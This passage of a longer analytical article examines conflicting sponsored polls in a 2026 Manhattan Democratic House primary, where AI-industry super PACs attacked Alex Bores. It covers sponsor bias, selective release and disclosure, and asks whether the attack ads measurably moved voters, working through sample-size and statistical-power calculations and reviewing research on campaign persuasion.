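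A third poll from the same days came closer to Leading the Future's result. GQR, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 500 likely voters from 25 February to 2 March. It drew them from the voter file, called cell phones and landlines, and weighted the answers to match the regions and demographics of the electorate it expected. Conway's campaign commissioned the survey, according to City & State's *Poll*, which first reported it.

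Schlossberg had 25%, Conway 16%, and Bores and Lasher 11% each, with 33% undecided. The same test as before gives these comparisons:

| | GQR poll | Gap from the Public First poll, in standard errors | Gap from the Leading the Future poll, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlossberg | 25% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Conway | 16% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Bores | 11% | 4.2 | 0 |
| Lasher | 11% | 3.8 | 2.6 |

A sudden rise in support for Bores and Lasher between 25 and 26 February cannot explain why the Public First poll had them so much higher, because GQR was polling on both days of that survey and for three days afterward. An unlucky sample of 300 at Schoen Cooperman is also less likely, now that GQR has found the same figure for Bores. The long list of names looks weaker still as an explanation, because Bores also had 11% in GQR's poll, which offered only the four main candidates and "some other candidate".

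The agreement does not prove that 11% was right. Two polls can share an error if they reach the same kinds of people or make the same assumptions about turnout. Schoen Cooperman's methods are unknown, so nobody can tell how independent the two results were. The match could also be partly chance, because with samples of this size, true results up to about 4.5 points apart could both have come out at 11%. The two firms' figures for Lasher, 11% and 6%, differ by somewhat more than chance would usually allow, although the gap becomes borderline once weighting is taken into account.

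Both polls may also have measured fame more than considered preference. City & State reported that GQR gave respondents no information about the candidates beforehand, and concluded that the results probably reflected mainly name recognition. The Public First poll offers some support for this. Its respondents were most likely to have an opinion of Schlossberg, followed by Conway, Bores and Lasher. The Leading the Future poll ranked the four in the same order, and GQR's did too, except that Bores and Lasher tied.

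If that is right, the low figures for Bores and Lasher fairly described how voters answered in February without first hearing about the candidates, but were a poor guide to their choices after months of campaigning. The high figures in the Public First poll could have overstated the two men's support at the time and still been a better guide to the later race. City & State noted that political insiders already considered Bores and Lasher the front-runners.

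GQR's client also had an interest in the outcome. Conway was competing with Bores for the same votes, so both polls that had Bores at 11% came from sponsors who wanted him to lose. Neither is neutral evidence against the third poll, which was also partisan.

### Selective release

Groups publish polls to persuade people. Donors and endorsers prefer candidates who can win, and in a primary without a runoff many voters do not want to waste their vote on someone in fourth place. The pro-Bores groups could use a narrow lead to argue that he had survived the attacks. Conway's campaign could present Conway, a late entrant, as the main alternative to Schlossberg, and GQR's memo is headlined "Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary". Leading the Future could use a third-place result for Bores to suggest that supporting him was a bad investment.

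A sponsor that dislikes a poll's result can keep it private. New Jersey Globe, a political news site, reported an example from a 2026 Democratic primary in New Jersey. An internal poll from 30 March to 1 April had Adam Hamawy far behind, with 5%. That figure was released only alongside a later internal poll that had Hamawy in the lead, after a super PAC had reported spending $1 million on supportive ads. The earlier poll made the later one more impressive, but the public might never have seen either if Hamawy had still been at 5%.

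Publishing only the most favorable of several sound polls could not plausibly produce the nine-point gap on Bores by itself, let alone the 13-point gap on Lasher. Suppose that true support for Bores was 15%, and that each side ran three polls with samples of the size used here and published the one it liked best. On average, the highest of three polls with 608 respondents would have him at 16.2%, and the lowest of three with 300 would have him at 13.3%, a gap of about three points. With ten polls on each side, the gap would be a little over five points.

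Selection could have a larger effect if a sponsor also chose among methods, for example by preferring a firm that relied on text messages or one that expected an older electorate. A sponsor could do this without asking for a dishonest poll, by repeatedly hiring a firm whose usual methods produce results that suit it. There is no evidence that any of the three sponsors did this.

Leading the Future gave Transformer the figures from its most recent poll, which had Bores at 11%, rather than those from its earlier February poll, which had him at 9%. This counts slightly in the group's favor, because a group that cared only about finding the lowest number would have used the earlier poll. It is not known whether the pro-Bores groups or Conway's campaign had other polls that they kept private.

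### What research measures about biased polls

Researchers who study polling errors usually start with house effects, a firm's tendency to lean one way across many polls. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) estimated these for polls of US presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. Some firms leaned toward Democrats and others toward Republicans, with a small overall skew toward Republican candidates. According to the paper, a lean may be unintentional. SurveyMonkey's results, for instance, favored Democrats, possibly because the firm reached a younger population online.

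That research does not provide a correction for the New York polls. A house effect is specific to the polling firm, which may work for many clients. Measuring one also takes a long record. The firms in the study averaged 41 polls each and none had fewer than eight, while Public Policy Polling had one public poll of this primary in February and Schoen Cooperman had two. A firm's lean toward Democrats or Republicans in presidential polls is also little help in predicting which of four Democrats it will overstate support for.

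The election forecasting model in *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) has separate terms for the pollster, for telephone or internet polling, for polls of registered or likely voters, and for differences in how readily each party's supporters respond. All voters in New York's closed primary were Democrats, but a similar problem could arise if Bores's supporters were more willing than Schlossberg's to answer a text message. The model has no separate term for who paid for a poll.

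Forecasters can estimate such effects because they have many polls that combine the same features in different ways. The two New York polls differed in firm, sample, list of names and perhaps several other respects, so comparing their totals cannot show how much each difference mattered.

A sponsor's influence is even harder to measure. Researchers can compare published sponsored polls with election results, but they can't include the polls that sponsors withheld. If the published polls lean toward their sponsors, the reason may be biased methods, selective release or both. It is reasonable to be wary of all three polls in this race and to give more weight to findings that did not suit the sponsor, such as Schlossberg's first place in the poll for Conway. It would be wrong to subtract a standard number of points from the sponsor's preferred candidate.

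### Disclosure standards

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, runs a voluntary Transparency Initiative whose members promise to disclose how they conduct their polls. Emerson College Polling's *Checklist for AAPOR TI Survey* (2022) shows what this involves for a poll of an earlier Democratic primary in the same district. The disclosures cover who sponsored and conducted the poll, where the money came from if the sponsor was only passing it on, the population, the dates, and the exact wording of the questions, including any earlier questions "that might reasonably be expected to influence responses".

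That last requirement is especially relevant here because Public Policy Polling's full questionnaire shows that respondents had heard all four names before the vote question. If the firm had published only that question, readers would not have known to raise the objection.

The next table applies the same tests to all three polls, and adds survey mode, weighting and crosstabs.

| | Public First poll | Leading the Future poll | GQR poll for Conway |
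|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | not in the pollster's document; press reports differ | known from press reports | not in the memo; City & State identified the campaign |
| Wording of the vote question | public | not public | only the choices, through City & State |
| Earlier questions | public | not public | not public |
| How the firm identified likely voters | one question about usual voting | not public | voter file, with no exact rule |
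| Dates | public | public | public |
| Survey mode | public | not public | public |
| Weighting | not public | not public | described in general terms |
| Crosstabs | public | not public | campaign declined to share them |

All three sponsors deserve criticism, Leading the Future most of all. City & State could not review GQR's neighborhood breakdown or full list of questions, so readers had to take much of the Conway campaign's poll on trust. The pro-Bores groups allowed much more scrutiny of their poll but did not describe how it was weighted, a serious omission because who led depended so much on respondents' age.

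Schoen Cooperman could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing its survey mode, age breakdown and questionnaire. The first two would show whether it reached many more older people than Public Policy Polling did, and the questionnaire would show whether respondents heard the four main names before they chose. If both firms had similar samples and asked similar questions, that would rule out most of the innocent explanations, and the most likely one left would be a difference in who agreed to answer. Without those details, differences in age, mode, attention to politics and question order all remain possible causes, and nobody has shown how much any of them contributed.

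## What voters had heard about Bores

In late February and March 2026, two pollsters asked Democrats in the district what they had heard about Bores and what they thought of him. The answers help to show whether people had noticed the attack ads against him and whether their opinion of him had fallen, but not whether the ads changed anyone's vote.

### What the Public First poll found

After respondents had chosen a candidate, Public Policy Polling asked how much they had "seen, heard, or read" about Bores lately. Twenty-seven percent said a lot, 28% some, 25% just a little and 18% nothing at all. Eight in ten had heard at least a little about him almost four months before the primary. The firm did not ask the same question about the other candidates, so the poll does not show how unusual that was.

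It then asked whether what they had heard was mostly positive, mostly negative or a mix. Fifty-six percent said mostly negative, 9% mostly positive and 28% a mix, and 8% were not sure.

The document does not state whether people who had heard nothing about Bores were also asked this second question, but they probably were not. Among landline respondents, 27% had heard nothing about him, but only 6% were unsure about the tone. If everyone had answered both questions, at least a fifth of landline respondents would have described the tone of something they had just said they hadn't heard. The 56% is therefore probably a share of the 80% who had heard something, or about 45% of the whole sample.

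Even 45% is a lot, but the attacks began long before the supportive ads. Bores's own advertising cannot have played a part, because his campaign first bought ads in New York on 11 May, according to AI Directory's summary of an article in The Verge.

But neither question mentioned ads. Someone who had read that a super PAC was spending millions to defeat Bores had also heard about him, and might have called the story negative because it was about attacks, or positive because it made him sympathetic. Such coverage was plentiful. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, wrote that he "swiftly became a nationally recognized cautionary tale". He was also getting attention for his technology background and his work on AI regulation, as Tom Allon, the publisher of City & State, said in the local news article *Race for Congress* in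 late March. The 56% therefore measures the tone of everything people had heard about Bores, and the ads' share of it is unknown.

### What the Hart poll found

Hart Research Associates' document on its poll of 9 to 13 March names no sponsor, but published lists of polls attribute the poll to Bores's campaign. Both sets of answers about what voters had heard therefore come from polls sponsored by Bores's side of the race.

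Public Policy Polling asked whether, in "the past few weeks", people had "heard, read, seen, or received any communications" about Bores. The 41% who said yes then said whether the information was mostly positive or mostly negative. The firm published the results as shares of all respondents, with 20% saying mostly negative, 14% mostly positive and 7% mixed. Much of the difference between these figures and the 56% and 9% in the Public First poll disappears when both polls use the same base. The table is based on the assumption that Public Policy Polling asked about tone only if a respondent had heard something.

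| | Public First poll | Hart poll, March |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard something about Bores | 80% | 41% |
| Of those, mostly negative | 56% | 49% |
| Of those, mostly positive | 9% | 34% |
| Of those, a mix | 28% | 17% |
| Of all respondents, mostly negative | about 45% | 20% |
| Of all respondents, mostly positive | about 7% | 14% |

Among people who had heard something about Bores, the share who had heard something negative differs by seven points between the two polls, within the margin of error of about nine points for that comparison. The real differences are in how many people had heard anything about him and how many had heard something positive.

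Wording probably explains a good part of the difference in exposure. Public Policy Polling offered "just a little" as an answer, and a quarter of respondents chose it. Hart's question required a yes or no, so someone who faintly remembered an ad could easily have said no. Without the "just a little" group, the Public First figure drops to 55%, still 14 points higher than Hart's. The time frame may account for some of the rest. Hart asked about "the past few weeks", which went back to about mid-February, whereas a person asked in February about "lately" might have included the television ad that Think Big launched in late January.

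The 25-point gap in positive answers is harder to explain. Public Policy Polling offered "a mix of both" as a choice. Hart recorded mixed answers, but its question mentioned only mostly positive and mostly negative, which would have pushed some people to pick a side. Mixed and unsure answers together were 19 points lower in the Hart poll, so even if all of those people had chosen "mostly positive", 6 points of the gap would remain. Supportive advertising could plausibly explain some of the rest, since much of it was new in late February and Hart's respondents had more time to see it. The two firms may also have reached different kinds of people.

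### What people thought of Bores

Both firms asked for opinions of the candidates before the vote question.

| | Public First poll: favorable | Unfavorable | Not sure | Hart poll: positive | Negative | Not sure or don't know the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | 25% | 19% | 56% | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| Lasher | 25% | 9% | 66% | 37% | 6% | 57% |
| Conway | 31% | 25% | 44% | 33% | 25% | 41% |
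| Schlossberg | 32% | 28% | 40% | 45% | 22% | 33% |

Bores's figure rose from 25% to 37% in under two weeks, while Lasher's also rose 12 points and Schlossberg's rose 13. The cause was probably something that affected several candidates, rather than a recovery by Bores alone. One possible cause is the answer scale. Hart let people choose "somewhat positive", and 24 of Bores's 37 points came from that answer. Someone who only mildly liked a candidate might have told Public Policy Polling "not sure".

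Comparing Bores with Lasher within each poll avoids this problem, because the same people were asked about both men in the same way. Both were state legislators with a base in one half of the district, and the AI groups had attacked only Bores. In each poll the two had the same favorable rating, but Bores's unfavorable rating was higher than Lasher's, by 10 points in the Public First poll and 11 in Hart's. Chance would rarely produce differences that large, since the margin of error in each poll is at most about five points.

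### Evidence that the attacks were landing

Bores's higher unfavorable figures are the best evidence in these polls that the attacks had hurt him. They are also fairly credible, because pro-Bores groups and his own campaign had no reason to want a result showing he had at least twice as many detractors as Lasher. The 56% figure deserves a little more caution because it suited the argument that Bores was surviving heavy attacks.

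Most people who had heard mostly negative things about Bores, however, did not view him unfavorably. About 45% of the Public First sample had heard mostly negative things, whether or not they believed them, and only 19% had an unfavorable opinion of him. Even if everyone with an unfavorable opinion had heard mostly negative things, they would make up less than half of that 45%.

The crosstabs show how differently people responded to similar information.

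| | Heard a lot or some | Mostly negative | Favorable to Bores | Unfavorable to Bores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 45 | 65% | 58% | 40% | 10% |
| Aged 46 to 65 | 44% | 52% | 23% | 18% |
| Over 65 | 57% | 58% | 15% | 26% |
| East Side | 57% | 53% | 32% | 13% |
| West Side | 56% | 60% | 19% | 26% |
| Men | 63% | 57% | 36% | 15% |
| Women | 51% | 55% | 18% | 23% |
| Landline | 54% | 55% | 14% | 24% |
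| Text message | 57% | 57% | 31% | 17% |

Among both the youngest and the oldest respondents, 58% said what they had heard about Bores was mostly negative. Yet the youngest were four times as likely to view him favorably as unfavorably, while clearly more of the oldest viewed him unfavorably than favorably. The 16-point age gap in unfavorable opinion and the 13-point gap between the East Side and the West Side are both well beyond their margins of error, about seven and six points respectively.

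Bores was the only one of the four candidates whose unfavorable rating rose with age. Older Democrats had the lowest unfavorable figures of any age group for the other three: 5% for Lasher, 16% for Conway and 20% for Schlossberg. Something specific to Bores was therefore putting off older voters, and the attacks are an obvious possible cause. They may have worked better on people who watch more television, although older respondents did not report hearing more about him than younger ones.

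The pattern on the West Side also fits. 26% of West Siders disliked Bores, while only 10% of East Siders disliked Lasher, the West Side's own legislator. Local rivalry may explain some of the dislike of Bores, but if it were the main reason, East Siders should have disliked Lasher to a similar degree. East Siders may also have been harder to persuade about Bores because he had represented many of them since 2023 and they had other information about him.

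This evidence doesn't measure how opinions of Bores changed, because no public poll asked about them before Think Big's first ad in December. His unfavorable figure could already have been higher than Lasher's. There was a baseline in the New Jersey primary in which a super PAC supported Adam Hamawy. New Jersey Globe reported that Hamawy's favorable rating rose from 11% to 40% between two internal polls, and his unfavorable rating from 2% to 7%. The super PAC's ads were the most likely explanation, though not a certain one.

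### The claim that the attacks backfired

West Side Spirit reported in March that Bores believed the attack ads were helping more people learn his name. Brad Carson of Public First went further in a statement to Transformer, describing Bores's lead as "the result" of the effort to smear him.

The argument about name recognition is serious in New York, where few House candidates can afford much television. "You'd kill for any bit of air time," the political operative Lis Smith, who ran Pete Buttigieg's 2020 presidential campaign, said in an article carried by The Verge Today. Bores entered the race in October against several better-known candidates with wealthy backers. On this view, Think Big was paying for exposure that he could not have bought himself.

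The polls suggest that Bores was better known than Lasher. In the Public First poll, 44% of respondents had an opinion of Bores and 34% had one of Lasher. In the Hart poll, the figures were 54% and 43%.

Bores's advantage over Lasher came entirely from outside his home area, the East Side. In the Public First poll, 55% of respondents on each side of the district were not sure what they thought of Bores. Lasher was just as well known on the West Side, his home area, but 75% of East Siders had no opinion of him. A district-wide advertising campaign and the news coverage that followed it could produce this pattern by making a local legislator known beyond his own neighborhoods.

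On the West Side, away from his home area, 19% of voters liked Bores and 26% disliked him. On the East Side, away from Lasher's home area, 14% liked Lasher and 10% disliked him. Bores was therefore five points ahead of Lasher on likes, which could be chance, and 16 points ahead on dislikes. If Lasher is a fair guide to how Bores would have stood without the attacks, the attacks had made Bores better known mainly by making more people dislike him.

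Lasher's ratings may not be a fair guide to what Bores's would have been without the attacks. Lasher had Nadler's endorsement and a long career in city politics, and Bores could have been much more obscure. If only 10% of voters would have liked Bores and 5% would have disliked him, his actual 25% and 19% would be a slight improvement in the balance of opinion and a large increase in the number of people who liked him. That is possible, but it requires Bores to have been far less popular than Lasher, who had spent two fewer years in the Assembly.

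The evidence for the claim is stronger among younger voters. They had heard the most about Bores and mostly described it as negative, yet they gave him the best ratings of the four candidates. Some may have liked him more because the AI industry was attacking him. Others may have liked his record on AI or his background in technology, regardless of the ads. The poll has no question that separates these reasons.

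The attacks could also have helped Bores without directly improving anyone's opinion of him. They brought him allies, since money from the Public First network arrived only after Leading the Future had singled him out. They also made AI a bigger part of his campaign. In a spring essay, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, a supporter wrote that until Leading the Future named Bores its top target in November, they had expected him to talk little about AI because few voters cared much about it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) similarly reported that industry-backed groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters nationwide.

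Whether this backfired depends on what Leading the Future wanted. The same essay argued that the group did not expect its spending to work by lowering Bores's chances. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" that they will become targets if they regulate AI without the industry's input. If that was the aim, Leading the Future could accept making Bores famous in Manhattan as long as legislators elsewhere still saw him as a warning, which they would have less reason to do if he won.

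## Whether the polls could show the ads working

The effect of an ad campaign is the difference between a candidate's support with the ads and what it would have been without them. A poll taken during the campaign measures only the support with the ads. Think Big had been attacking Bores since December, so by late February nobody could observe the race without those attacks.

### What each side needed to prove

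Researchers call the missing number a counterfactual. For Bores, the calculation would be

effect of the ads = support with the ads − support without the ads

Brad Carson of Public First said that Bores's lead was "the result" of the smear effort. That would be true only if Bores's support would have been below 20% without the ads. The milder claim that the attacks had failed requires that his support would have been about 20% anyway. The Leading the Future poll would be evidence of damage only if his support would otherwise have been above 11%. Neither poll shows what his support would have been without the ads.

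The table works through three invented values for his support without the ads.

| Support without the ads | Effect if 20% was right | Effect if 11% was right |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | up 12 points | up 3 points |
| 15% | up 5 points | down 4 points |
| 25% | down 5 points | down 14 points |

The ads hurt Bores if he was leading with 20% but would have had 25% without them, and they helped him if he was in third place with 11% but would otherwise have had 8%. Neither "Bores leads despite the attacks" nor "Bores is at 11% after the attacks" shows whether the ads worked, because neither compares his support with what it would have been without them. Settling which poll was more accurate would not have changed that.

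The $2.55 million that Transformer counted paid for both attacks and support. If the attacks lowered Bores's share by four points and the supportive ads raised it by four, his share would not have changed, although both campaigns had worked. Think Big's decision to target Bores also brought him allies and news coverage, so the effect of that decision differs from the effect of its ads alone.

### How much money came before the interviews

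Money spent after the interviews could not have affected the answers. The table compares the dated payments in Transformer's campaign finance tracker with the days the two firms were polling.

| Poll | Against Bores, before the first day | Against Bores, by the last day | Jobs and Democracy PAC for Bores, before the first day | Jobs and Democracy PAC for Bores, by the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
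| Earlier Leading the Future poll, 4 to 9 February | $710,773 | $1,138,026 | none | none |
| Leading the Future poll, 22 to 25 February | $1,632,154 | $1,632,154 | $137,760 | $279,285 |
| Public First poll, 26 to 27 February | $1,632,154 | $1,632,154 | $279,285 | $467,985 |

Dream NYC reported to the FEC that it had spent about another $110,000 in support of Bores by 13 February, including a $54,500 television buy. Together, the two sides had spent about $2.0 million by the end of the Leading the Future poll and $2.2 million by the end of the Public First poll. The $2.2 million includes $188,700 dated 27 February, which can hardly have reached many people before they were interviewed, so $2.0 million is the more realistic ceiling for both polls. Most of the remaining money was the $317,272 that Think Big spent on 2 March.

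All of the money against Bores went through Think Big. Leading the Future itself had reported no independent expenditures by the end of April, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026). An appendix to the complaint gives the stated purpose of each Think Big payment but not the candidate. Matching it to Transformer's list by date and amount gives this breakdown of the $1.63 million:

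| Purpose | Amount by 20 February | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Digital advertising | $597,641 | 37% |
| Cable television | $330,721 | 20% |
| One payment for cable, digital and print together | $326,003 | 20% |
| Direct mail | $317,789 | 19% |
| Text messages | $60,000 | 4% |

Official records support these figures. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026) lists the same $118,350 for Think Big's independent expenditures in 2025. Think Big's filing of 14 February lists a running total of $1,217,294 for 2026, which matches the sum of the tracker's entries through the previous day except for one mailing of $81,623.

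The dates are less exact than the amounts because they show when Think Big paid or committed to pay, and a payment can buy ads that run for days or weeks afterward. In the same filing, the ads and mail against Bores have a payment date of 13 February and start dates between 12 and 14 February, but no end dates. Some of the cable and digital advertising from 20 February may have run after both polls had closed.

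The totals also leave out any spending that the groups did not have to report as being for or against Bores. Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which promotes the industry more generally and does not disclose its spending in the same way. Campaign Legal Center lists three Think Big payments of about $200,000 each for "texting services" on 27 February, which the group reported as overhead without naming a candidate. The payments came too late to affect these polls much, and nothing connects them to Manhattan.

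### The change between the two Leading the Future polls

When Transformer published its article in March, only one firm had polled the race twice. Schoen Cooperman found Bores at 9% in early February and 11% later that month. Comparing two polls by the same firm avoids some differences between pollsters if the firm used the same methods both times.

The margin of error for the change is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference between the two polls. With 300 people in each poll, this is 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91/300 + 0.11 × 0.89/300) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. The real change could therefore have been anything from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 6.8. In a sample of 300, the reported increase is the difference between about 27 people and 33. If nothing had changed in the district, chance would produce a difference of two points or more about 40% of the time.

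The polls do not show that the attacks were hurting or helping Bores. They are also poor evidence that the attacks had no effect. If his support had fallen from 9% to 7%, two polls of this size would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, his support would have had to fall to about 3.5% or rise to nearly 17%. Weighting would make a change even harder to detect.

Comparing Bores with Lasher also does not show whether the ads worked. Bores led Lasher by one point in the first poll and five points in the second. But that four-point improvement has a margin of error of 6.6 points, because it depends on four uncertain numbers instead of two. Lasher is also a poor baseline, because an ad that moved a voter from Bores to Lasher would change both candidates' shares.

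Even much larger polls would have lacked a baseline, because Think Big had already spent $710,773 against Bores before the first one began. If the December and January ads had done most of the damage, Bores could already have been at 9% because of them, and the second poll would not have shown it. The two polls could measure only the combined effect of what changed between them. Those changes included roughly $494,000 in further attacks, about $250,000 in support, and a February endorsement of Bores by Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the Upper East Side in Congress for three decades. A rise of two points could have come from any of these.

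Comparing Bores's 9% in the earlier Leading the Future poll with his 20% in the Public First poll would be worse. The two firms' results for him differed by nine points in the same week of February, so most of the apparent rise would be a difference between pollsters.

### How many interviews a reliable answer would take

Suppose Bores's support really rose from 20% to 22%, and one firm polled before and after, drawing a new random sample each time. The chance that the firm would detect the change is the test's statistical power. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real change.

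With n people in each poll, the standard error of the change is

√((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.78)/n) = √(0.3316/n)

To count as more than chance at 95% confidence, the change that the polls report has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. But reported changes scatter around the real one. If the real change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all pairs of polls would fall short. For 80% of them to succeed, the real change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The requirement is therefore

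0.02 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.3316/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × 0.3316/0.02² = 7.84 × 0.3316/0.0004 ≈ 6,500

That is 6,500 interviews in each poll, or 13,000 altogether. The Public First poll had 608. Detecting a larger change takes far fewer interviews, because the formula divides by the square of the change.

| Real change | Interviews needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 20% to 21% | 25,600 |
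| 20% to 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% to 23% | 2,900 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 |

Polls of 300 people are therefore suited to detecting a rise of about ten points from this starting level. Detecting a two-point rise from 9% would take about 3,500 interviews per poll, fewer than for the same rise from this higher level, because chance differences are smaller when a share is closer to zero.

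These are minimum figures for simple random samples. The Tavern Research poll in May had an implied design effect of about 1.6, and similar weighting would raise the 6,500 to 10,400. Even without weighting, 13,000 interviews would be about one for every eight of the 107,890 people who voted in June. At a 1% response rate, a pollster would have to attempt 1.3 million contacts to complete them. A repeated cross-section of this size was not practical in a single congressional district.

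Interviewing more people would not remove every error, either. If Bores's supporters became more willing to answer surveys after reading about the AI industry's campaign against him, his share would rise in the polls even if nobody changed their mind. A modest change in their willingness to respond could produce a two-point shift, and interviewing 6,500 people would measure that misleading shift more precisely without correcting it.

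### What research has found about campaign ads

The best evidence on persuasion comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign will contact and later survey both those voters and the ones left alone. Because the two groups differ only by chance at the start, researchers can use the uncontacted voters' answers to estimate how the contacted voters would have answered without the contact. The New York polls lacked this comparison.

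Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. They then ran nine of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero. They concluded that zero is the best estimate of the effect of both contact and advertising in general elections. Much of their evidence is about personal contact, such as conversations at the door, so it is less informative about television and digital ads.

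The exceptions were cases where campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately. Persuasion appeared in those cases but then faded. The February polls were similar because the interviews took place almost four months before the vote, while ads were still running. Some movement in those polls would have been plausible, though it might have been of little use for predicting the June vote.

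Primaries can also be different. An article reposted by Clyburn for Congress, a campaign website, describes one of the pair's experiments in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. Working America, a labor-backed group, canvassed voters for Jim Kenney six weeks before the election. A week later, the conversations had raised his support by 11 points, and most of the effect lasted until the end of the campaign. This very large effect is good evidence that Democratic primary voters can be persuaded. But a canvasser gets far more of a voter's attention than a mailer or a cable ad does.

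In the 2006 race for governor of Texas, the governor's campaign let Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and colleagues randomize when its television ads began in different media markets, and how many ran. They published the results in 2011 in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* The campaign spent about $2 million on the ads, close to the sums in Manhattan, and the researchers interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. The ads raised the governor's support by several points, but the gain had mostly gone within a week or two. A poll taken during a burst of advertising can therefore give a very different result from one taken shortly afterward. The Texas ads promoted a well-known incumbent, so they are a better guide to how quickly effects fade than to how well an attack on a state legislator would work.

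*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, found that advertising had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. It also found that ads worked mainly by persuading people, not by getting a party's supporters to vote. The study covered US general elections from 2000 to 2018 and compared changes in advertising with changes in the vote, including between neighboring counties in different television markets. It was not randomized, but comparing neighboring counties rules out many other explanations. The larger effects in races for lower offices give some reason to expect ads about Bores to have more effect than ads about a presidential candidate.

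Experiments that show people ads inside a survey have generally found small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments, and reported in 2020 that the average ad changed vote intentions by less than one percentage point. The effects were similarly small for attack and positive ads, and for the primaries and the general election. That last result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that primaries are easy to influence. But the candidates in those ads were among the best-known people in the country, while more than half of the Manhattan respondents had no opinion of Bores.

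Attack ads do not seem to be especially effective. Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner reviewed 111 studies of negative campaigning in 2007 and found no good evidence that it is an effective way to win votes, although people tend to remember it better. An attack can also lower opinion of the attacker. Think Big faced less of that risk because it was not on the ballot, so voters could not punish it by choosing someone else, but they could still sympathize with Bores.

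All of this work predates the AI super PACs, so none of it tested an ad about AI regulation or one where the industry's involvement had itself become a campaign issue. The 2026 New Jersey primary, where Adam Hamawy's support rose after a super PAC's ads, is more recent and has a similar electorate. But it has the same basic weakness as the New York evidence, because there was only one poll before the ads and one after, and no comparable group of voters who missed them.

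### Why a crowded primary may be different

In a general election, most voters can choose almost entirely by party, and an ad has to compete with a preference that many of them have held for years. In New York's closed primary, every candidate was a Democrat and the policy differences were small. When an interviewer asked Bores for a policy disagreement with Lasher, he could not name one. A voter could switch from one to the other without giving up much.

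Voters also knew little about the candidates, and about a third were still undecided in late February. An ad about Bores's work at Palantir could be the first thing a voter learned about him, but it would add less for someone who had followed his career in the Assembly.

Because turnout in primaries is low, each dollar may also have more influence than it would in a general election, as Transformer noted. The $1.63 million that Think Big had spent by late February comes to about $15 for each person who voted in June. A general election campaign could rarely spend that much per voter against one House candidate.

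There are reasons to doubt that the effect was large, though. Ads can sway uncommitted voters more easily, but so can endorsements, debates and other groups' ads in reply, and four months of those were still to come. Primary voters are also more interested in politics than most people, so many had other sources of information. And several candidates stood to gain from any voter Bores lost, so even a successful attack might not have shown up in a poll as a clear gain for anyone.

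Based on the research, the ads could plausibly have had an effect of a few points in either direction in February, or almost no effect. An effect of around ten points is hard to rule out for unknown candidates, but in the closest example, from Philadelphia, it took conversations with voters. The two Leading the Future polls could reliably detect only changes of more than five points, so they were least useful for detecting the small effects that were most likely.

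### Designs that could have answered the question

The most practical experiment would have used direct mail. Think Big bought four mailings against Bores before the late-February polls. It chose the addresses, so it could have left a random group of households off the list and then surveyed people in both groups. Any difference in support for Bores, beyond what chance would explain, would have been an effect of the mail. Detecting a two-point difference would have required surveying about 6,500 people in each group if the pollster interviewed them only once. If it had also interviewed them before the mailing, and their first answers accounted for half of the variation in their later ones, about 3,250 people per group would have been enough.

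Campaign groups do run experiments like this. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) described how Working America used early trials to find the kinds of voters its canvassers could persuade. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition.

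Television ads are harder to randomize in Manhattan. The Texas researchers could vary the ads across media markets, but the whole 12th district lies in one broadcast market. Digital ads, and cable ads on systems that can send different ads to different homes, offer more control. Think Big could have divided the district into small areas, shown its ads in a random half of them, and compared the official precinct results in June. Precinct totals are public, so the secret ballot would not have prevented this, and the test would have covered everyone who voted instead of the few who answer surveys. But some people would have seen the ads at work or heard about them from neighbors, which would have shrunk the difference between the areas. The results would also have come too late to settle the argument in March.

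A quicker option was a survey experiment, in which a random half of respondents watch the ad and the other half watch something unrelated before everyone chooses a candidate. Either group could have done this in a few days. It would have shown whether the Palantir ad made Democrats less likely to choose Bores just after watching it. The effect would probably be larger in the experiment than on television, where people look away, forget, and see ads from the other side.

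The last possibility is a panel, meaning a survey that returns to the same voters. Two separate samples differ partly because they contain different people, and a panel removes that source of chance. The number of people needed is

n = 2.80² × (s − d²)/d²

where s is the share of people who either joined or left Bores between the interviews and d is the net change in his support. If 6% joined him and 4% left, then s is 0.10, d is 0.02, and the panel needs about 1,950 people. That makes 3,900 interviews instead of 13,000. With more movement in both directions, as one might expect in a race with so many undecided voters, the saving is smaller. If 11% joined and 9% left, the panel would need about 3,900 people.

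Some people drop out of a panel, and being asked about Bores in one interview may make the rest pay more attention to ads about him. A panel alone also cannot identify the cause of a change, since the same voters would have heard about the endorsements too. Asking them whether they remember the ads is a poor solution, because people who already dislike a candidate may be more likely to remember an attack on him. A panel would be most convincing if combined with one of the experiments, so that exposure to the ads was random.

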